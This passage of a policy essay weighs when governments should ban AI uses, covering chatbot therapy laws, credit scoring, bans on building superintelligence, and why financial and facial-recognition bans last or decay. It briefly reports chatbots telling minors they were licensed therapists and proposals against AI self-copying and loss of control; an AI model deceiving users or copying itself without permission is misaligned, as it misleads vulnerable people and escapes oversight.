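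AI control of nuclear launch fails the visibility test because no foreign inspector can see how a government has wired its launch system. It still qualifies for a ban because few governments want to give AI that control, and a ban that nobody can verify is more likely to hold when breaking it brings little advantage.

Social scoring by public bodies leaves evidence, because when a city refuses someone a flat, that person can appeal and a court can demand the reasons. Emotion recognition at work is harder to notice, because an employer can run it on recordings of calls. The employer would also lose little under a ban, because it can ask its staff how they are.

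California has chosen a narrower rule for software at work. According to WilmerHale, a law signed on 30 September 2026 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss staff. The state's chamber of commerce objected that the definitions were too broad. The word "solely" may be a bigger problem, because a manager can approve the software's recommendation without reading it. The same word may cause problems in the EU's ban on crime prediction.

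Credit scoring doesn't meet the criteria for a ban because its benefit is too large. If the yearly benefit in the invented example were $60 million instead of $10 million, a ban would be the worse option even if everyone obeyed it. Without software, lenders would go back to relying on loan officers' judgement, which can also be biased. Lenders control much of the information about their own models, but borrowers either repay or don't, so a regulator can check predictions against results. It could also compare refusals between groups of applicants.

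### Chatbot therapy

AI therapy is the hardest current case, and American states have responded to it differently. According to *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*, Nevada became the first state to ban AI from mental health treatment in June 2025. Illinois followed in August.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer or advertise therapy, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes, but they need a client's written consent before using AI on a recording or transcript of a session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions, or write treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The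 Act does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

Seven states had banned therapy chatbots by November 2026, including Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). In October, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), written for an app company, gave a different list because Moen counted only laws he could read in an official text. His list included Utah, which allows such chatbots on conditions. Utah's law requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, protect users' privacy and limit its advertising to them, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). Moen also found twelve laws on companion chatbots, in eleven states, that require referrals to crisis services and disclosure that the user is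 talking to a machine.

California would have joined the states with bans, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its bill on 30 September 2026, after it had passed 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Earlier that month he had signed a law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue.

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. PYMNTS reported that it would have kept minors away from companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Almost any chatbot might do that once in a million conversations. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported Newsom's concern that the bill could unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots at all, which would have made D very large.

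**Benefits.** There is fair evidence that chatbots help people with mild or moderate mental health symptoms. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, describes a pooled analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people. Chatbots reduced depression by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would leave the average user less depressed than about 60 percent of the comparison group. They reduced anxiety by somewhat less. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues that tested a generative AI chatbot for a month with 210 patients. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that the trial was the first of its kind, that symptoms improved, and that patients felt about as strong a bond with the chatbot as people do with a human therapist.

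But a specialised product may not be much better than an ordinary chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, gave 44 adults a therapy app for three weeks, asked 60 to talk to ChatGPT instead, and gave 43 nothing. On the main depression scale, both chatbot groups improved by nearly half a standard deviation more than the group given nothing. The therapy app did no better than ChatGPT, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The trial was small, recruited partly through another app from the same parent company, and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

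**Harms.** That exclusion is common, so the trials provide little evidence about the people in most danger. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) covers them better. It surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The benefits were widely shared, but people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more harmful behaviour by the chatbot and more reliance on it. They and others with severe problems were also less keen for a chatbot to alert crisis services. The survey covered only people who already used AI, so it can't measure how often chatbots do harm.

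Even rare harm could affect many people. Varadarajan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

Bans on AI therapy work quickly on companies that call their product therapy. Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, soon stopped letting people in Illinois set up profiles, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). But AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* points out that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist although OpenAI doesn't market it as one, and that the law gives little guidance on such borderline products.

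Suppose 1,000 people in a town use chatbots for emotional support, 900 of them on general chatbots and 100 on therapy apps. A ban closes the apps, and half of their users switch to a general chatbot. That leaves 950 people still using chatbots for support, so s is 0.95. These figures are invented, but the survey makes a high s plausible. Most of the people in it were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden others. They would still have that reason after a ban on therapy apps, and they could still use a general chatbot.

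Switching from a therapy app to ChatGPT could make things worse. The therapy app that Kuta and colleagues tested detected talk of self-harm and sent users to national helplines. ChatGPT has protections of its own, and nobody has shown that therapy apps are safer in general, but a regulator could require the apps it licenses to include this kind of detection and referral.

Supporters of the bans have a stronger case about clinics. Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored the Californian bill, said in a statement from his office that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals "but it cannot be the professional itself". Without a ban, a clinic or an insurer could replace therapists with software to save money, and patients might have no choice. A therapist who breaks the rule can lose a licence, so there should be much less evasion of this part of the ban.

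The Illinois ban also blocks what may be the safest way to use a chatbot. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that mental health apps make ordinary therapy more effective when they support patients between sessions. An Illinois therapist may not offer a client a therapeutic chatbot and read the conversations each week, but the client can still use ChatGPT unsupervised. Allowing supervised use, with the patient's consent, would keep a person in charge and produce evidence about who benefits.

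The criteria support a narrower ban on chatbots that claim to be licensed or human therapists. Anyone can check for the claim, and removing the lie sacrifices no legitimate benefit. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told the Daily Herald that the deception in marketing these tools was obvious. Kentucky's attorney general sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026, alleging among other things that some of its chatbots had told minors they were licensed professionals. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* describes that case and a May 2025 federal ruling that a chatbot can count as a product, which lets families sue over defective design.

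For the rest, crisis referrals, independent audits and liability look better than a ban. These measures would reach the general chatbots that most people use, and the companies behind them are large enough to pay damages. The case for managing the risk would weaken if audits showed that chatbots kept encouraging suicidal users despite the safeguards. But a ban would then have to cover emotional conversations with any chatbot, and it is hard to see how a state could enforce that.

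### The cost to innovation

Opponents of bans argue that nobody can know today what a technology will be good for. A ban fixes B at its present value, while the real benefit may grow for decades. Companies and regulators also improve safeguards partly by watching them fail, so q may fall over time under managed permission, but a ban prevents that learning. In one American survey of 1,058 adolescents and young adults, 13 percent had already asked generative AI for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those found it helpful, according to *Governing AI for Mental Health*.

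The objection is weaker for bans on a particular use, since researchers and companies can keep developing the technology for other uses. Inventors also respond to bans by looking for substitutes. Permitting a use under conditions burdens newcomers too, since a small company may find it easier to avoid a short list of forbidden uses than to document that it meets a long list of conditions.

Where the benefit is uncertain and the harm is reversible, the innovation argument should usually win. It has little force against undressing tools.

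### Bans on building AI

All these rules apply to what people do with finished systems. Some proposals would instead ban building certain kinds of AI. The main reason, given by Schwab and colleagues, is that a model's ability to produce sexual images of children depends on how its developer trains it, but people can make the images anywhere the model is available. Policing a few developers is easier than policing millions of users, and rules on use are usually enforced only after someone has done harm.

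Two public appeals in 2025 asked for prohibitions of this kind. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an appeal for clear and verifiable thresholds, and compares the idea with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. The call's supporters give examples of both uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without permission.

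In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The proposal is a moratorium with no fixed end date and no exception for careful developers.

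The existing alternative to a ban is managed permission, mostly run by the companies themselves. Sixteen AI developers made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks specifying which model abilities would make them pause or add protection. Jackson and colleagues find that these thresholds are mostly qualitative. A company might promise to act if its model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether it does, and pressure to release the model could sway the company's own judgment. Developers and outside evaluators can find many dangerous abilities in frontier models, but they can't yet reliably show that a model lacks one or that monitoring would catch its misuse.

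Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that state a probability of harm, so that crossing one would trigger a pause or an audit. Such thresholds would be closer to bright-line rules, but someone would still have to estimate the probability from very little history.

A ban on building AI systems also has to define which systems it covers. Regulators could define them by the computing power used in training, as California's law on frontier models does with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training on that scale needs large data centres, which are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold would gradually allow more dangerous systems.

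The formula also needs a correction here, because it assumes that if a tenth of the use survives a ban, a tenth of the harm does too. Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous superintelligence and a ban stops nine of them. If one such system could do all the harm, the ban has only delayed it. The delay may still be worth a lot if people use the time to make safeguards work, but it is worth much less if the tenth developer is the most reckless.

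A required wait between models is a cheaper way to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the invented example, delaying a benefit of $10 million a year by 75 days costs about $2 million. The wait is worth that cost if testers use it to cut the surviving harm from 30 percent to less than 28 percent. It would not help if testers had no good tests to run, and rivals abroad could keep working in the meantime.

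Since the possible benefits and harms of superintelligence are both enormous, the dispute over banning it mostly depends on q and s. Supporters of a ban think that nobody knows how to control such a system, so nearly all the harm would get past the safeguards. Many opponents think that rival countries would build it anyway, so nearly all the activity would survive the ban. Both may be right, in which case neither policy would work until governments could check what their rivals were training.

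## What makes a ban last

A ban can be the right choice and still not last long. The table gives the year each of eleven bans and separations took effect and the year it was first loosened.

| Rule | In force | First loosened | By whom | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall separation | 1933 | 1987 | Federal Reserve | Let banks' sister companies earn up to 5 percent of revenue from securities closed to banks |
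| Onion futures | 1958 | Never | | |
| Blinding lasers | 1998 (agreed in 1995) | Never | | |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1999 (agreed in 1997) | 2025 | Five member governments | Gave notice that they would leave the treaty |
| Event contracts on gaming | 2011 | 2024 | A federal court | Ruled that an election is not a game |
| Volcker Rule | April 2014 | January 2014 | Regulators | Exempted some securities that smaller banks held |
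| British ring-fence | 2019 | 2025 | The government | Raised the size threshold and exempted more banks |
| Police facial recognition, San Francisco | 2019 | 2019 | City supervisors | Exempted devices with the function built in |
| Police facial recognition, New Orleans | 2020 | 2022 | City council | Replaced the ban with managed permission |
| Police facial recognition, Virginia | 2021 | 2022 | State legislature | Replaced the ban with managed permission |
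| The EU's prohibited AI practices | 2025 | Not yet | | |

*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) describes how regulators adopted the Volcker Rule in December 2013 and made an exception to it within a month, because smaller banks would otherwise have had to take large losses on one kind of security. The rule did not take effect until April 2014.

Lawmakers or regulators loosened five of the eleven rules within about six years. That fits research on American government programmes that the political scientist Eric Patashnik described in an interview with the Niskanen Center. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending, or 34 to 40 percent over the decade. Programmes that survive the decade are much less likely to change afterwards, though Patashnik names Glass-Steagall as an exception.

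The table covers only changes to the rules. In New Orleans, the police broke the ban while it was in force (see "American bans on police facial recognition"). A ban that nobody enforces may remain law indefinitely, because nobody needs to repeal it.

### Patashnik on supporters

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traces what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. According to Brown University, where he teaches, the book argues that the reforms that last break up the old alliance of interests around a policy and permanently change its politics. A law may give some people a benefit they will defend, lead companies to make investments that pay only if the law stays, and divide or weaken its opponents. A later government that dislikes the law will then find it hard to reverse.

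A law can also turn people against it. The IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts Patashnik's example of a 1988 reform of Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Its members had to pay higher premiums at once for benefits they would get later, and Congress repealed the law after they protested. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want analysts to ask before a law passes whether it will build or undermine its own support.

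Glass-Steagall fits this account well. Securities firms such as Morgan Stanley built their businesses around its separation of commercial and investment banking and spent years defending it. But most bans produce few such defenders. A San Franciscan spared a wrongful arrest by the city's ban on police use of facial recognition will never know it, while the police know exactly what they gave up. Most bans spread their benefits thinly and impose large losses on a small group, a combination Patashnik regards as a warning sign.

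The theory explains the ban on blinding lasers less well, which has had few active defenders for decades. That ban has probably lasted because armies gave up little by accepting it, and a ban may not need supporters if its opponents have little to gain from ending it.

### Coffee's cycle

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, expects most financial reforms to decay. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) builds on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, well-funded groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. A crash interrupts this pattern because voters are angry and an ambitious politician finds it worthwhile to organise them and pass a law. When the anger fades, the industry is still there and lobbies for weak rules, light enforcement and eventually changes to the law. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

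Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, asks why Glass-Steagall lasted half a century when regulators and Congress began cutting back the Dodd-Frank Act within a few years. He suggests that the public could recognise the villains of the 1929 crash, and that people may have liked a law that seemed meant to keep banks small. After 2008 the aim was to reduce systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down other firms. Few voters cared about it, and the banks could argue that looser rules meant more lending.

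His strongest example is a set of rules that never took effect. In 2010 Congress told regulators to restrict bonuses that encouraged bankers to take reckless risks. Their 2011 draft would have let each large bank's board decide which of its traders took enough risk to be covered. Regulators produced another draft in 2016 but adopted neither.

Coffee's theory works less well outside banking. In New Orleans, rising murders led the council to end its ban, so public alarm can loosen a rule as well as tighten one. *How Reform Happens*, a study of 3,590 successful and failed reforms in 189 countries from 2005 to 2022, found that rules had become friendlier to business in some fields but not others. *After Dodd-Frank* found that small advocacy groups had mattered in carrying out the American financial reforms, which a theory based on money and organisation would not predict.

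The cycle also doesn't show whether loosening a rule weakens it or corrects it. Dodd-Frank imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion of assets, and Coffee accepts that this threshold was probably too low. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, which he thinks may be too high. The mortgage lender Countrywide, which was close to insolvency when Bank of America bought it in 2008, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

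In 2018 Coffee saw no such retreat in Europe. He thought this was because lobbyists there had no single party or leader to win over, but he allowed that the retreat might only be slower. Since then Britain has loosened its bank ring-fence, and the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems while adding two prohibited practices. So far the EU's AI bans have held better than its high-risk rules, which depend on standards and authorities that were not ready in time.

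### Romano's case for expiry dates

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, also thinks that crises produce financial laws, but she worries that the laws last too long. She argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that legislators have to act when they know least about what went wrong, so they turn to existing proposals. Repeal is then difficult, because both houses of Congress and usually the president must agree. She points out that Congress took decades to repeal Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking, even though many people thought it was flawed.

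Romano wants such laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress passes them again. Under her proposal, described in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Congress would include criteria for judging each law in its text, and independent experts would assess the rules against them. Romano also proposes a timetable to prevent committees from delaying action on the experts' recommendation. She thinks companies would lobby less fiercely the first time if they knew Congress would reconsider the law.

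Coffee objects that the industry would capture the review. Romano replies that hearings and independent experts would make capture harder. But an expiry date also means that a rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote in both houses. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have repealed the Volcker Rule, but the Senate did not, so the rule survived. If the rule had been due to expire that year, the same disagreement could have ended it. Romano's timetable would force a vote, but a majority in one house could still let the rule expire by voting no.

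The evidence can also come too late. The best available study of the Volcker Rule, by Falato and colleagues, appeared in 2021. Six years after Dodd-Frank passed, Congress would have had to rely on earlier, less favourable work such as Keppo and Korte's. Romano would allow a postponement if regulators had not finished the rules, but the effects of a finished rule also take years to measure.

Romano and Coffee can both be right about Glass-Steagall. Congress left the text alone for 66 years, which fits Romano's argument, but by the end the Fed had loosened its interpretation of the law, which fits Coffee's. Laws are hard for Congress to repeal, as Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* argues, while agencies can change their rules much more easily. In the table, Congress was never the first to loosen one of its own bans, but city councils, which can do so with a single vote, did loosen theirs.

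*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the premise that Romano and Coffee share. It argues that many kinds of events lead to financial laws and that the coalitions behind them rarely last, sometimes breaking up before the vote. If so, a law passed in calm times also needs new defenders quickly.

### Wording, numbers and exemptions

The onion ban names a product that anyone can recognise, and nobody has had to interpret it (see "Two American bans in derivatives, on onion futures and on event contracts"). But a clear rule can still be weakened. According to Romano, Britain chose its ring-fence over a copy of the Volcker Rule because it is so hard to tell a bank's own bets from its trading for customers. The ring-fence instead depends on which company in a group made a loan, which supervisors can easily see. Ministers still loosened it after six years, because the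 law let them change the thresholds.

It therefore matters more who can change the key terms. The Fed could raise its percentage limit under section 20 of the Glass-Steagall Act without Congress, while section 21, which contains no quantity, is still in force (see "The Glass-Steagall separation of commercial and investment banking"). Writing a number into the statute stops the regulator from changing it, but legislators can still be persuaded to. Congress raised the Dodd-Frank Act's $50 billion threshold after eight years because it covered banks that few people thought dangerous. A law can avoid some of this by linking a threshold to the size of the market. If Parliament had tied the ring-fence's £25 billion threshold to total deposits, a 40 percent rise in deposits would have brought it to £35 billion without a change to the rule.

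Exemptions need similar care, because having too few can also shorten a ban's life. San Francisco's ban overlooked phones that recognise their owners' faces, and the city had to amend it after seven months. It is safer to allow the obvious exceptions at the start and make the person who wants one prove that it applies. The EU does this with live facial recognition, where police need a national law and then a judge's approval for each use (see "The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices"). Regulators moved the other way with the Volcker Rule in 2019, when they dropped the presumption that a position held for less than 60 days was a forbidden bet. Coffee quotes a critic who said the change would make it a "we'll-take-your-word-for it" kind of rule.

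### Reports and reserve powers

The reporting requirement probably did more than any other feature of the Volcker Rule to make it work (see "The Volcker Rule against banks trading for their own profit"), but it did less to protect the rule from being loosened. The banks' trading figures were confidential, so campaigners could not use them to defend the rule, and in 2019 regulators excused banks with less than $20 billion of trading assets from reporting. Published figures would give a ban's supporters something to cite. The European Commission must publish annual figures on live facial recognition, which could serve this purpose if governments send it the data.

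The British regulator's power to break up a bank that tries to get round the ring-fence may have deterred banks from trying (see "The British ring-fence around retail banking"). But the power is aimed at banks, and the government loosened the rule. A reserve power can discourage companies from evading a ban, but it does little to stop a government from weakening one.

### Supporters, neighbours and suppliers

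A ban is more likely to last if somebody benefits from it and can sue to defend it. Suing works only if the ban is clearly worded. The securities firms sued the Fed over its 1987 decision and lost most of the case because the wording of section 20 was ambiguous. American states, which have gambling taxes and licensing systems to protect, have done better against sports contracts on federal exchanges, winning three of the four federal appeals decided so far.

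Supporters may defend a ban for reasons that have little to do with the harm it is meant to prevent. Licensed therapists, for example, benefit from state bans on AI therapy, so those bans may outlast the evidence for them. Women whose pictures are used by undressing sites are in a weaker position to defend a ban, because they can complain to a national authority but the AI Act gives them no right to sue the supplier themselves.

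Coffee proposes that Congress, when it passes a reform, also create a small watchdog to stand in for the missing supporters. Its members would choose their own successors, and the industry would fund it. It would comment publicly on any proposal to change the rules, and could perhaps delay one for up to a year. A board that picks its own members could become complacent or extreme, and Congress could abolish it. Still, the watchdog would cost little and give regulators an expert critic to oppose the lobbyists.

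Bans also fail because of what neighbours do. Five countries decided to leave the landmine treaty because Russia had never joined it (see "Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons"). San Francisco wrote its ban to cover results that officers obtained from others, but it could not bind the police in Daly City. A legislature with no power over its neighbours can sometimes regulate suppliers instead, such as the payment companies and web hosts that undressing sites depend on.

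### What is different about AI

Most financial bans cover an activity that a firm could stop without closing its other businesses, but a general-purpose AI model uses the same abilities for forbidden and lawful work. An image generator that can draw a realistic body can be used to make a fake nude of a stranger or to illustrate a medical textbook. Banning the model would block too many lawful uses, so legislators ban the harmful use or require safeguards. A safeguard requirement can weaken without a vote if a regulator accepts a slightly less effective filter as the state of the art.

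Definitions also go out of date faster for AI. A fixed money threshold usually becomes stricter over time, because growth and inflation push more firms over it. A fixed threshold for the computing power used in training covers more developers as chips get cheaper, but it also misses more of the dangerous models as training methods improve. Lawmakers therefore face complaints that it is too strict and that it is too weak, and both may be fair.

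One alternative is to define a ban by what a model can do, but governments have not agreed on how to describe it. Schwab and colleagues found four different approaches to the risk that people lose control of an AI system:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that hurt or deceive people on their own.
- New South Wales, in Australia, sets limits on a system copying itself and asks for a working off switch.
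- India's guidelines ask for human approval of critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice for model developers tells a company when not to proceed.

The four all use different thresholds, so a company that passes one country's test has done little to show that it would pass another's. Only one of the 127 prohibitions in the survey covers help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and none covers a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The survey left out national security laws, which may contain some rules on those dangers.

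Loosening a ban is harder to reverse when the ban covers downloadable models. Congress could separate commercial and investment banks again, though it would be expensive. But if a government lifts a ban on releasing some kind of model, even briefly, it can't recall the copies that people download in the meantime, so the effects may be permanent.

Many AI bans also assign no one to watch for breaches. Schwab and colleagues found this in 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, 30 percent call for monitoring without saying who should do it, and only 14 percent (about eight prohibitions) name an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a purchasing ministry in Japan. German banks' default estimates show what can happen when the regulated party does the measuring (see "Bank capital rules that rely on the banks' own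 risk models").

Even the EU's AI Office has no explicit duty to watch for breaches of a prohibition, although it can investigate companies. Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research test the most advanced models before release, but they do so because developers agree to it, and no law in the survey requires it. The survey covers only what the texts specify, so a regulator may be checking for breaches without a written duty, though a written duty is harder to drop when budgets are tight.

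### When the ban is a mistake

The features that make a good ban last can also keep a bad one in place. In June 1720, during the South Sea Bubble, a British share mania that collapsed later that year, Parliament forbade people to form joint-stock companies without a royal charter. Coffee notes that the South Sea Company itself supported the ban because it would remove competitors. Parliament did not repeal the ban until 1825, by which time canal and railway builders needed to raise large sums from many investors.

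Whether a ban should have an expiry date depends on how likely it is to be a mistake. Let p be that probability, L the yearly cost of keeping a mistaken ban, and H the yearly cost of losing a sound one. Suppose an expiry date raises the chance that a mistaken ban ends by u, and the chance that a sound one ends by v. The expiry date is worth having when

p × u × L > (1 − p) × v × H.

In an invented example, a mistaken ban costs $20 million a year and losing a sound one costs $50 million a year. An expiry date raises the chance of ending a mistaken ban by 60 percentage points and a sound one by 15. If p is the probability that the ban is a mistake, the expiry date has an expected benefit of p × $12 million a year and an expected cost of (1 − p) × $7.5 million a year. It is therefore worth having if the ban is more than about 38 percent likely to be a mistake. If losing a sound ban would cost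 $500 million a year, that threshold rises to about 86 percent.

A ban on undressing tools is very unlikely to be a mistake, so an expiry date would add risk for little gain. An expiry date makes more sense for the state bans on AI therapy, since the evidence on benefits is growing and a wrong decision is easier to correct (see "Criteria for banning an AI use, tested against the cases"). A ban on building superintelligence should not lapse on a fixed date, because the possible loss is enormous. Its supporters proposed keeping it until there is broad scientific agreement and public support, which avoids a fixed date, though someone would have to decide when that condition had been met.

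A scheduled review is a middle option between a permanent ban and an expiring one, since the ban stays in force unless lawmakers vote to end it. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, required the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needed changing. Britain reviewed its ring-fence in this way in 2022, but the panel had only about three years of experience to judge by, and no crisis had tested the ring-fence.

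A successful ban also removes the evidence a review needs, because it leaves no lawful users to study. Romano also proposes letting regulators grant waivers for small experiments, which would help. A state that bans AI therapy could let a few clinics offer chatbots under a therapist's supervision and compare their patients with those of other clinics before the law comes up for review.
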